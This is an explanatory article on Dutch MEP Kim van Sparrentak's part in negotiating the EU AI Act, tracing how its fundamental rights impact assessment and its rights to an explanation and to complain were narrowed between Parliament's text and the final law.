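# Kim van Sparrentak on fundamental rights impact assessments and redress in the EU AI Act

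## Van Sparrentak's role in the AI Act and their case for rights-based rules

Kim van Sparrentak is a Dutch politician from the green party GroenLinks who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019 and won re-election in June 2024. Van Sparrentak works mainly on digital policy and negotiated the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, for Greens/EFA, the Parliament's group of green and regionalist MEPs. According to the CPDP conference's speaker profile, *Kim van Sparrentak*, the MEP also led Parliament's report on addictive design.

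Two of the Act's safeguards apply when an organisation uses AI to make decisions about people. Before first using a system, some organisations must write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out how the system may harm people's rights and what the organisation will do about it. After a decision, the person affected can complain to a regulator and, in certain cases, demand an explanation. The European Commission's original proposal included neither safeguard. Parliament pressed for both, with van Sparrentak as one of its negotiators.

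In Parliament, a rapporteur leads the work on a law, and the other political groups each send a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for them. Two committees shared the AI Act, so it had two rapporteurs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei for the internal market committee (IMCO) and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache for the civil liberties committee (LIBE). Greens/EFA also had two shadows, van Sparrentak in IMCO and the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky in LIBE. The two Greens/EFA shadows negotiated the Act together, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's short biography *Sergey Lagodinsky*, so it is hard to say which of them won any particular clause.

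### How the Act works and how it became law

The Act sorts AI by the harm a given use may do. It forbids a few uses, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk systems and few or none on most others. A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes hiring, education, public benefits, credit scoring and policing. Large general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules.

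Most duties fall on the provider or the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer (the "user" in the Commission's draft) is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. If a software firm sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The job applicant is an affected person, meaning someone who is the subject of a decision an organisation makes with the help of AI.

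The Commission presented its proposal in April 2021 and the Council, where the national governments sit, adopted its version in December 2022, according to the legal publisher Chambers. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary in the European Parliament's legislative database. It took that position into the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree a final text. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a last session of some 38 hours. Parliament approved the outcome on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Act entered into force in August 2024, though most of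 its duties were to apply later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend it through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Why the 2021 proposal gave affected people so little

Under EU product law, the maker of a toy or a machine checks it against legal requirements before sale, documents the result and attaches the CE mark. National authorities then monitor the market and can order dangerous products withdrawn. The buyer has no role in this process and benefits only if the maker and the authorities do their work.

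The Commission applied that pattern to AI. A Dutch government paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, lists the proposal's requirements for high-risk systems: a risk analysis, good data, accuracy, robustness, security and room for human oversight. Providers had to show in advance that their systems met these requirements, which the Dutch government described as taking human rights into account. But the required transparency was for the organisations deploying the systems, which mostly had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Someone refused a job or a benefit could not have used the proposed Act to ask why or to complain to a regulator, and would have had to rely on other laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

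The legal power that the Commission used is part of the explanation. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a resolution adopted in March 2024, cites Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as the basis of the proposal. Article 16 concerns personal data, and Article 114 exists to keep the single market working, usually through common requirements for products. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the final Act rests on the same two articles and does contain individual rights.

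A check before sale is weak because much of the harm depends on what the deployer does next. If a model that flags benefit claims as suspicious is wrong one time in five, its errors do little harm when an official phones the claimant before acting, but people can lose their homes if the agency stops payments at once. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) records Benifei setting out Parliament's answer in plenary on 13 June 2023. Companies and public authorities using high-risk AI would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights in the specific context of use. People harmed by a system would gain rights to a judicial remedy, to an explanation and to representation in a collective action.

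### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch politicians already had a case of this kind at home. In the *toeslagenaffaire*, the tax authority penalised tens of thousands of families for alleged childcare benefit fraud, often on suspicion alone, and demanded the money back. Many of the families had low incomes or belonged to ethnic minorities, and the debts pushed them into poverty. More than a thousand of their children ended up in foster care. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The national privacy regulator later fined the tax authority €3.7 million over an unlawful fraud blacklist.

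The authority had used a self-learning algorithm, the risk classification model, to pick out claims that looked incorrect or fraudulent. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the officials who reviewed the selected files could not see why it had selected them. Amnesty International called the model a small but important and neglected part of the scandal in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of questions and answers about its investigation. Harsh repayment rules, and the officials and judges who applied them, did much of the damage, and no assessment of an algorithm would have fixed that.

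The 2021 proposal would probably have helped somewhat. An agency that builds such a model for itself is both its provider and its deployer, so the tax authority would have had to examine its data and document the system. The parents would still have had no right under the Act to learn why the authority had singled them out. Amnesty International (2023) argued in a briefing on Dutch algorithm policy that it is practically impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias. If that is right, other safeguards are needed however well the provider tests its system.

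The affair changed Dutch politics on this subject. In a Senate debate published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, one senator blamed AI for contributing to the scandal and also cited SyRI, a risk-scoring system aimed at people on welfare that a court in The Hague had stopped in 2020. Both cases had led the senator and a colleague, Jeroen Recourt, to propose a Senate working group on AI.

### What van Sparrentak said

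Van Sparrentak spoke in Dutch in the same plenary debate as Benifei and began with the kind of profiling that the scandal had exposed, without naming the scandal. The MEP asked whether computers should decide who will turn out to be a fraudster or a criminal based on where people live, which sports club they belong to and what their parents do for a living. Van Sparrentak was proud of several results from the year and a half of negotiations. The first was a strong right to information and explanation, so that people would never stand empty-handed in front of a computer, and the second was a mandatory human rights test before anyone deploys risky AI.

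Van Sparrentak explicitly and personally endorsed the impact assessment and the right to an explanation, in two of about twenty sentences. The rest covered street surveillance, discriminatory data, the power of large technology companies, environmental reporting and a European path between Chinese surveillance and American "tech capitalism".

Van Sparrentak mentioned neither safeguard the next day in *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies*, the Greens/EFA press release on the vote of 14 June 2023. They wanted AI to work for "people, society and the planet, and not for surveillance states or tech capitalism", welcomed binding rules for models like ChatGPT, and credited the group with the environmental provisions. In the same release, Lagodinsky claimed credit for the impact assessment as one of several obligations that "we have succeeded in adding". The most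 likely reason is that the two divided the work, since Lagodinsky's committee dealt with fundamental rights. Benifei's S&D group also claimed credit, announcing that it had greatly improved the Commission's proposal, and the Danish liberal Karen Melchior told the plenary that the Legal Affairs Committee had voted for the right to an explanation and a right to recourse.

After the December deal, van Sparrentak gave an interview to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, published as *Europarlementariër Kim van Sparrentak (GroenLinks)*. It was mainly about industry. Van Sparrentak said that the law had been "quite watered down", that the big technology companies ought to be delighted, and that their lobby had been of unprecedented size. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (Vranken, 2023) had made a similar charge for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory a month earlier. Van Sparrentak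 gave one example, an extra filter that tests whether a system is really harmful, which the MEP said would not exist without the lobby. This appears to mean the rule that lets some systems on the Annex III list escape the high-risk label. If so, Parliament's own position already had a version of it. The Czech MEP Kateřina Konečná, of The Left, had complained in the June debate that AI used in hiring, dismissal and education would not automatically count as high-risk. Van Sparrentak did not mention the impact assessment or people's rights to redress in the interview.

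Van Sparrentak returned to the scandal, still without naming it, in the final debate in March 2024 (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2024). They said that Parliament had managed to learn from earlier mistakes with AI, and that people would always get an answer about certain government decisions "instead of facing a computer that says 'no'". They named the scandal a day later in the Greens/EFA press release on the final vote, giving the Dutch childcare benefits affair as the example of a computer leaving people empty-handed and promising that the Act would prevent a repeat. Van Sparrentak thus used the case to argue that the people affected should get answers. In both the speech and the release, they again left the impact assessment to Lagodinsky.

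| Statement by van Sparrentak | Surveillance | Discrimination | Corporate power | Environment | Impact assessment | Explanation or redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 13 June 2023 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Press release, 14 June 2023 | yes | in passing | yes | yes | no | no |
| Computable interview, after the December 2023 deal | in passing | in passing | yes | no | no | no |
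| Speech, 12 March 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Press release, 13 March 2024 | yes | yes | yes | in passing | no | yes |

Five statements are a small sample, and a speaker with two minutes chooses the points most likely to get attention. Still, corporate power is the most consistent theme, and it continued to feature after the negotiations ended. *Kim Sparrentak is namens de EU in Silicon Valley* (Meyer, 2025), an article in the newspaper Trouw, has a line about people serving as "human guinea pigs" in its headline. The impact assessment comes up once in the five statements. In March 2024, Van Sparrentak also told the plenary that the Act still lacked stronger bans, binding environmental standards and mandatory testing for all large language models, but did not list a stronger impact assessment or wider rights to complain.

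Some of Van Sparrentak's March 2024 promises went further than the law. They told the plenary that nobody would ever again be "classified as a criminal or fraudster purely based on a calculation". The Act forbids predicting solely from a profile that someone will commit a crime, but agencies may still use AI to help decide on public benefits, under the conditions for systems listed in Annex III. On the day of the vote, Amnesty International adviser Mher Hakobyan said that the legislation "fails to take basic human rights principles on board". Van Sparrentak's own group was also divided. Patrick Breyer, one of its German members, called on colleagues to reject the Act because it regulated mass surveillance instead of banning it.

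### The case for a lighter law

The opposite worry, which has a serious argument behind it, was that Parliament had added too much to a law about products. The provider knows how the system works, and one thorough check by the provider serves every customer. Assessments by each deployer repeat part of that work and may also repeat the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky processing of personal data. A large bank can absorb the cost of these assessments more easily than a firm of twenty people.

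Nobody in the two plenary debates explicitly asked for the Act to remain a product-safety law. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who handled the file for the Legal Affairs Committee, came closest. In June 2023 he complained that fear had driven many of the proposals, and asked negotiators to remove overlaps with other digital laws and make compliance easier for small firms. In March 2024 he warned that the EU might become the world's parking-ticket office. Svenja Hahn, who negotiated for the liberal Renew group, also warned of overregulation, and thought Big Tech would cope with the remaining bureaucracy better than smaller companies. But Hahn also wanted stronger protection of civil rights, so the two camps overlapped.

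Industry bodies were blunter. Achim Berg, president of the German digital association Bitkom (2023), said on the day of Parliament's first vote that the Act must not become an "AI prevention act". CCIA Europe, the lobby group for large technology firms, complained in *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) that the negotiators had sacrificed future-proof legislation for a quick deal. In these statements, both bodies objected to the weight of the law as a whole, and neither singled out the impact assessment or the right to an explanation.

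Van Sparrentak replied in the interview with Computable that most companies had little or nothing to fear, because the great majority of the AI they would roll out fell outside the high-risk category. The MEP added that requiring some thought before systems reach the market could do no harm. This argument answers Voss and Bitkom reasonably well, but it is harder to reconcile with the promise that nobody would again stand empty-handed against a computer. The impact assessment and the right to an explanation apply only to high-risk systems, so they can protect fewer people if fewer systems count as high-risk.

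## The fundamental rights impact assessment, from Parliament's text to the final law

### The demand in 2021 and 2022

In November 2021, seven months after the Commission published its proposal, 123 civil society organisations signed a joint statement with nine recommendations for the AI Act. They wanted deployers of high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it, and to publish the result. Benifei and Tudorache left this out of their draft report of 20 April 2022, though they gave deployers other duties, such as telling people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The coalition replied, in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, that without an impact assessment the Act would offer no meaningful way to hold deployers to account.

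Benifei had agreed by 30 June 2022, when the two lead committees debated some 3,000 amendments. He called the assessment a crucial point that was missing from the Commission's proposal, though his own draft hadn't included it either. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*, several other political groups shared his group's position. The article doesn't name those groups or mention van Sparrentak.

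The Greens had tabled a full text two weeks earlier. Amendment 1671, dated 13 June 2022, is listed under Lagodinsky's name in *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)* on Parltrack, an independent database of Parliament's work. The entry does not name co-signatories. Green MEPs did sign some amendments together. Amendment 313, for example, appears both in that list and in Parltrack's *297 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2021/0106(COD)*, which covers another German member of the group. Whether Van Sparrentak signed amendment 1671 is unconfirmed.

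The amendment was stricter than anything that followed. It would have required every deployer of an Annex III system to publish an assessment before each new deployment and repeat it regularly while the system was in use. The deployer would have had to justify the use as necessary and proportionate, estimate the system's energy consumption, and consult the groups most at risk. If it could not find adequate steps to reduce the harms, it could not have used the system. Under Amendment 1561, certified third parties would also have confirmed that both the system and its use complied with the law. The Greens' list of what to examine (rights, the environment and the "broader public interest") closely follows the campaign coalition's wording, so they probably worked from its text.

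The Dutch liberal Sophia in 't Veld proposed a narrower version of the assessment that applied only to public authorities and EU bodies, according to Parltrack's *97 Amendments of Sophia IN 'T VELD related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The final law is closer to her version than to the Greens'.

### The Dutch model

Apart from the June 2023 speech, the clearest evidence of van Sparrentak's own work on the assessment is their invitation to Mirko Tobias Schäfer and Iris Muis of the Utrecht Data School to speak at a Greens/EFA event called Fundamental Rights in the AI Act. Schäfer and Muis had written the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) with Arthur Vankan and Janneke Gerards for the Dutch interior ministry. Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School was invited to the European Parliament* describes Schäfer and Muis's talk as inspiration for the assessment that the AI Act would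 probably contain.

The university's undated notice describes Parliament and Council as negotiating the final version, which fits the second half of 2023. But one of the other speakers was the Czech deputy prime minister Ivan Bartoš, whose country chaired the Council in the second half of 2022. Bartoš also led the Czech Pirates, who sat in the Greens/EFA group, so he would have been a natural guest in either year, and the event can't be dated more closely than 2022 or 2023.

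FRAIA, which the Dutch government published in 2021, is a manual for a discussion. A team that includes managers, lawyers and data specialists works through four sets of questions and writes down its answers:

1. Why does the organisation want an algorithm, and what legal basis does it have?
2. What data goes in, and how does the algorithm process it?
3. What will staff do with the output, and who supervises them?
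4. Which fundamental rights does the algorithm affect, and can the organisation justify that?

The last set has seven steps. The team identifies the right at stake, finds the specific law that protects it and judges how serious the interference is. It then states the algorithm's aim, asks whether the algorithm would achieve it, looks for a less harmful way to achieve it, and weighs the aim against the harm. If the Dutch tax authority had done this before the benefits scandal, its staff would have had to write down why foreign nationality belonged in a fraud model. They might still have convinced themselves that it did, since FRAIA has no pass mark and relies on the team's honesty.

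The Dutch parliament had already approved a motion calling for mandatory impact assessments before organisations use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The motion, which AlgorithmWatch cites, came from two MPs, Kauthar Bouchallikh and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz. Bouchallikh belonged to GroenLinks, van Sparrentak's party.

### Parliament's Article 29a

The amendments of 14 June 2023, which the European Parliament (2024) published in the Official Journal the following January, added Article 29a. The article required a fundamental rights impact assessment from any deployer of an Annex III system, public or private, with an exception for critical infrastructure. The deployer had to do the assessment before first using the system, could reuse earlier work in similar cases, and had to do a new assessment if circumstances changed.

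The assessment had nine parts. The deployer would first describe the system's purpose, where and for how long it would run, and which groups it was likely to affect. The deployer would then verify that the use complied with fundamental rights law, and set out the foreseeable impact on those rights, the specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable people, and any harm to the environment. Finally, the deployer would provide a detailed plan for reducing the harms and describe the arrangements for human oversight, complaints and redress.

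A deployer that could not produce such a plan had to refrain from using the system and inform the provider and the national authority. This was the strongest clause in the article, but the deployer itself would judge whether its plan was good enough. The Greens' amendment had required "adequate steps" and an estimate of how effective they would be, whereas Parliament's text required only that the plan be detailed.

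Deployers also had to notify the national authority and, as far as possible, involve representatives of the people affected. The article listed equality bodies, consumer agencies, social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions) and data protection agencies, which would have six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt from this consultation but still had to carry out the assessment. Public authorities had to publish a summary, as did "gatekeepers", the largest platforms under the Digital Markets Act.

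### What the trilogue changed

The Council's position of December 2022 contained no fundamental rights impact assessment, but in a document dated 10 July 2023, the Spanish presidency asked the member states whether they could be flexible on this point. Shortly before a trilogue on 18 July, Agence Europe's *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request* reported that the Council might agree to the assessment, subject to adjustments. This suggests that the later bargaining was mostly about how far the duty would reach, rather than whether to have one.

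The adjustments were large. Article 27, as adopted in 2024, covers only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

| | Greens' amendment 1671 (2022) | Parliament's Article 29a (2023) | Final Article 27 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All deployers of Annex III systems, and providers in part | All deployers of Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance, with the same exception |
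| When | Each new deployment, then regularly | First use, and again if circumstances change | First use, with updates if circumstances change |
| Necessity and proportionality | Yes | No | No |
| Environmental harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dealing with harm | Plans to reduce it, with expected effect | Detailed plan to reduce it | Measures to take if the risks materialise |
| Ban on use if harm cannot be reduced | Yes | Yes, if no detailed plan exists | No |
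| Consultation of affected groups | Required | Required as far as possible, except for smaller firms | Optional, in a recital |
| Publication | Results, by all deployers | Summary, by public authorities and gatekeepers | Summary, by public authorities, through the EU database |
| Regulator | No separate notification | Notified during the assessment, except by smaller firms | Receives the results |

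Parliament kept the principle, the timing and the focus on the specific context of use. It also gained a requirement that every deployer within Article 27, however small, send its results to the market surveillance authority. Otherwise the changes mostly weakened the duty. After the narrower scope, the most consequential change is probably the loss of the ban on use. Article 27 does not stop a local council from recording a serious risk of discrimination, describing what it will do if the discrimination happens, and then switching the system on, although other laws may.

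Consultation remains only in recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which encourages deployers to involve affected groups where appropriate. The publication duty also has an exception for police, migration and border authorities, which are among the deployers whose mistakes can do the most damage. They register their systems in a closed part of the database and don't have to supply a summary of the assessment.

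The Act sets maximum fines for deployers that break their general duties under Article 26, but its list of finable breaches omits Article 27, which requires the impact assessment. National governments may set their own penalties, so a council that skips its assessment could face a fine in one country and none in another.

*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2025) traces how the legislative process raised and lowered the protection of fundamental rights, and the impact assessment followed that pattern. No public comment by van Sparrentak on the narrowing of this duty has been found.

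### Three deployers under the two texts

Suppose a council uses AI to screen benefit claims, a bank uses it to score loan applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to rank CVs. All three uses appear in Annex III. Assume that the filter van Sparrentak criticised does not exempt any of these systems from being classified as high-risk.

Under Parliament's text, the council, the bank and the chain would all have had to assess the impact on fundamental rights. Each would have asked outside bodies for their views and waited up to six weeks for answers, unless the bank or the chain was small enough to be exempt. None could have used its AI system without a plan for reducing the harms. Only the council would have had to publish a summary of its assessment.

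Under the final Act, the council must still carry out the assessment, send the results to the regulator and put a summary in the EU database. The bank must also carry out an assessment because of what it uses the AI for, but it does not have to make the result public. The supermarket chain has no duty under Article 27.

The rule on who must carry out an assessment has odd results. If the council buys the same CV-ranking tool as the supermarket, it must assess the tool's effect on its own job applicants. The bank need not do so when it hires, because its duty covers only credit scoring. An applicant whom the tool marks down for a gap in their employment history suffers the same harm in each case. One defence of the distinction is that a job applicant can try another employer, whereas a citizen can't take their benefit claim to another council. That defence is weaker if many employers buy the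 same tool.

The cut matters less for the Dutch scandal that van Sparrentak repeatedly raised, because Article 27 clearly covers tax authorities and benefits agencies. Workers and job applicants in the private sector lost the most.

### The overlap with data protection law

The supermarket chain will probably have to do a data protection impact assessment anyway, since ranking CVs means processing a lot of personal data. Opponents of Article 29a argued that this assessment and the provider's own risk management were enough.

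The most detailed answer to the objection is *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023), a legal opinion from AWO, a firm that specialises in data rights. Lawrence-Archer wrote it on instruction and the campaign group Avaaz hosts it, so it is advocacy of a kind. Lawrence-Archer accepts that the two assessments have a similar structure, since both describe the planned use, set out the risks and list measures against them, but gives several arguments for having both.

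The GDPR only applies to personal data. Lawrence-Archer imagines police using anonymised crime statistics to decide where to patrol, which could send more officers into minority neighbourhoods without any data protection assessment. Other examples are a navigation app that sends traffic through quiet streets, a railway that raises fares at peak times and a border agency that predicts where migrant boats will appear.

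These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Article 29a covered only the uses listed in Annex III and exempted critical infrastructure, so Parliament's assessment would almost certainly not have covered the navigation app or the railway fares either. Lawrence-Archer also cites an AI safety component in a personal watercraft as high-risk under the Act but not under the GDPR. That system would be high-risk because of the product it belongs to, and Article 29a did not cover such products.

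Another example is software that schedules job interviews. It would count as high-risk because it is used in recruitment, though setting appointment times hardly threatens anyone's rights. The example shows that the two laws define high risk differently, but an opponent of Article 29a could also use it to question why such software needs an assessment.

The argument from practice is much better. Lawrence-Archer concedes that the "rights and freedoms" that the GDPR tells organisations to consider can include freedom of speech and protection from discrimination, and that official European guidance supports this interpretation. But the national guidance that organisations actually follow has a narrower emphasis. The French regulator's example of a risk is an employee bribed by a competitor to exploit weaknesses in a file system. The Irish regulator lists improper disclosure and keeping data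 too long, but doesn't mention biased algorithms. A supermarket that followed such guidance could carefully document who can open the CVs without considering whether the ranking disadvantages older applicants. The evidence is a handful of guidance documents, and Lawrence-Archer admits that nobody can prove the point conclusively because organisations rarely publish their data protection assessments.

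The provider's checks don't fill the gap either, because only the deployer knows what the system is being used for. Lawrence-Archer gives the example of a system that predicts how good someone is at solving problems. An online game might use it to set a new player's starting level, while a government office might use it to decide who gets a job interview.

The opinion's remaining argument was that the two assessments had different consequences. Under the GDPR, an organisation need not publish its assessment, must consult the regulator only if the risk stays high, and can usually proceed unless the regulator steps in. Parliament's article required wide consultation and put the duty to stop on the deployer. The trilogue removed both requirements, so the duplication objection is stronger against the final law than against the text AWO defended. The final law's assessment still differs in its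 explicit focus on fundamental rights, the automatic report to the regulator and the public summary from most authorities.

The fundamental rights impact assessment should add little paperwork where it covers the same ground as the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. Parliament wanted deployers to carry out the two together. Under Article 27(4) of the final law, the new assessment complements the GDPR one, so a bank that has already described its credit model for GDPR purposes can build on that work. This provision came under pressure again in the 2026 revision. The complaint about burden is plausible but hard to quantify, because neither Parliament's text nor the final law came with a reliable estimate of the cost to a small organisation.

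### Early evidence on whether Article 27 can work

The 2026 revision postponed the high-risk rules, so there is no body of completed Article 27 assessments to study. The nearest evidence is *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published in December 2025. The agency's researchers interviewed providers, deployers and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. Many of the organisations looked mainly at data protection and, to some extent, discrimination, and had no systematic way to examine other rights. The organisations also relied heavily on human oversight as a remedy, and the agency warned that self-assessment needs effective outside supervision.

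The interviews can't establish how common these habits are across the EU, but they support AWO's claim that organisations left to the existing rules tend to think about data first. They are also a warning about Article 27, because a new legal duty won't give a housing department the skill to judge an interference with family life.

Article 27(5) requires the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to develop a template questionnaire, including an automated tool, so that deployers can comply more simply. The office had not published it by November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. FRAIA requires a team to debate whether the aim justifies the harm, and a questionnaire that one employee can finish by ticking boxes would lose most of that debate.

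## The rights to an explanation and to complain

People affected by an AI system may never see the deployer's impact assessment. Van Sparrentak's promise that nobody would stand empty-handed in front of a computer therefore depended more on what people could do after a decision was made about them. The Commission's 2021 proposal had left this to other laws.

### What MEPs proposed in 2022

Benifei and Tudorache's draft report for the European Parliament filled part of the gap in April 2022. It would have let people affected by an AI system complain to a national authority if they believed the system had endangered their health or safety or breached their fundamental rights. The authority would have had to hear them, send a first response within three months and decide within six. If it ignored the complaint or missed a deadline, they could have taken the authority to court. The draft's chapter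 on remedies contained no right to an explanation and no collective action.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) welcomed the rights to complain and to go to court, which it had recommended. It noted that Voss's report for the Legal Affairs Committee also included a right to complain, but only about data protection breaches.

The Greens went much further in June 2022. Four of their amendments, which Parltrack reproduces, kept the rapporteurs' deadlines and added rights against the companies and agencies. Under amendment 2782, people could sue a provider or deployer directly, claim compensation for financial and other harm, and ask a regulator or court to stop the use of an unlawful system. Providers and deployers would also have had to run a free electronic complaints service. Amendment 2784 would have let non-profit organisations exercise these rights on someone's behalf or on their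 own initiative.

Van Sparrentak signed all four amendments. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) names van Sparrentak first on each, followed by Lagodinsky, Geese and the Finnish MEP Alviina Alametsä. The same four names appear on dozens of other Green amendments, so van Sparrentak probably signed the one on the impact assessment too.

Van Sparrentak is named first but may not have written the articles. Lagodinsky had tabled similar ones, mostly for consumers and "end-users", in the Legal Affairs Committee on 24 March 2022. They already included the three-month and six-month deadlines, in almost the same words that the rapporteurs used four weeks later. Either the rapporteurs borrowed from Lagodinsky or both worked from the same outside proposal. By signing, van Sparrentak still backed a stronger system of redress than their plenary speeches suggest, in which they mainly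 promised information, explanations and answers.

None of the four amendments contains a right to an explanation, although van Sparrentak put that right first among Parliament's achievements a year later. The Greens may have proposed one elsewhere in 2022, but this is unconfirmed.

Other groups besides the Greens proposed a right to complain. According to the voting list, The Left, the social democrats, the liberals and Voss's Christian Democrats each tabled a new Article 68a. These amendments would all fall if the committees adopted a joint compromise.

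### Parliament's Articles 68a to 68e

The text the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 had a chapter called "Remedies". Under Article 68a, any person or group could complain to the national authority about an AI system "relating to" them if they thought it infringed the Act, whether or not the system was high-risk. The authority had to tell them about the progress and outcome of the complaint. Article 68b let people challenge the authority's binding decisions in court, and sue if it failed to handle their complaint or left them without news for three months.

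The drafters had clearly worked from the GDPR. Article 68a refers complainants to a court remedy under "Article 78", which is where the GDPR provides one, but Article 78 of the AI proposal amended a directive on ships' equipment. Article 68b calls the complainant a "data subject". These errors are harmless, but they show that Parliament was mostly extending the existing remedies for complaints about personal data to complaints about AI.

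Article 68c created the right to an explanation. It applied when a deployer used the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that had legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person thought the decision harmed their health, safety, fundamental rights or socio-economic well-being, they could ask the deployer about the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the input data. EU or national law could allow exceptions if they were necessary and proportionate.

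Article 68d brought the Act under the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, which lets approved bodies such as consumer organisations sue traders on behalf of many consumers. Article 68e extended EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

By this point, Parliament had already dropped complainants' rights to be heard and to receive a decision within six months, both of which the rapporteurs had proposed. It had also dropped the Greens' proposed direct claim against providers and deployers, along with compensation.

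### What survived in the final Act

| | Rapporteurs' draft (April 2022) | Greens' amendments (June 2022) | Parliament (June 2023) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Affected people and groups | Any affected person or organisation | People and groups, about a system relating to them | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach |
| Authority's reply | First response in three months, decision in six | The same | Progress or outcome within three months | No deadline or express duty to reply |
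| Court action against the authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the Act |
| Court action and compensation against provider or deployer | No | Yes | No | No |
| Explanation from the deployer | No | Not in these four amendments | For all high-risk systems | For Annex III systems, except critical infrastructure |
| Collective action | No | By non-profit bodies, with or without a mandate | Under the consumer directive | Under the consumer directive |

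Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, even if the AI system involved has never affected them. This right is wider than in Parliament's version, because a trade union or campaign group can complain in its own name.

The complainant's position is much weaker once the complaint has been lodged, and is closer to that of someone reporting a faulty product than to that of a party in a case. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, but the Act does not oblige it to investigate a particular complaint or tell the complainant the outcome.

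The most serious loss was the right to take the authority to court. Without it, an understaffed regulator can leave a complaint unread at little legal risk. National administrative law may still allow a challenge, but the conditions will differ by country. Van Sparrentak promised in March 2024 that people would always get an answer about certain government decisions. That fits the right to an explanation fairly well, since this right binds the agency that took the decision, but it doesn't fit the right to complain.

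The right to an explanation, now Article 86, also became narrower. The version that member states' representatives endorsed in February 2024, which an independent website reproduces as *Article 68c*, already limited it to Annex III systems other than critical infrastructure. Someone affected by AI in a medical device, for example, can't rely on it. The deployer must explain the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision, but the final Act omits Parliament's references to input data and to harm to socio-economic well-being. It does, however, give people a right to "obtain" an explanation, whereas Parliament's text gave them a right to "request" one.

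Other EU or national laws may restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86. These restrictions will probably matter most in policing and migration. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The trilogue kept representative actions intact, but they only help consumers in disputes with traders. They probably cover a borrower whom a bank turns down, but probably not a job applicant or a family claiming childcare benefit from a tax authority. The Greens' amendment would have covered all three, but the final Act's collective remedy almost certainly excludes the kind of case van Sparrentak used to argue for the law.

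### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a tool to rank the CVs of 400 applicants for a shift manager job. A recruiter reads the CVs that score above 70 out of 100 and spends a few seconds on each of the others before rejecting it. One applicant, who spent two years at home caring for a child, scores 58 and receives a standard rejection. The chain did not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but the applicant will have some rights once the postponed high-risk rules apply.

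The chain must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and this applicant can then ask for an explanation. Hiring is an Annex III use, the chain relied on the tool's output, and losing the chance of a job very probably counts as a significant effect. The applicant only has to consider that the decision harmed their fundamental rights and doesn't have to prove it before asking.

A good answer would tell the applicant that the tool ranked every CV, that the recruiter barely looked at those scoring below 70, that theirs scored 58, and that the two-year gap was a main reason. The chain would not have to disclose the model or other candidates' scores. Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer. The Act's own list of finable breaches does not include breaches of Article 86 or of the duty to carry out an impact assessment.

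If the chain refuses, or its answer suggests that nobody was properly supervising the tool, the applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority can demand documents, order the chain or the provider to fix the problem, and impose fines for some breaches. Under the Act, it cannot award the applicant compensation or make the chain reconsider the application. To treat an unfair score as a breach of the Act, the authority would have to find a failure behind it, such as poor training data or missing human oversight.

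The applicant may have stronger rights under the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may take such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

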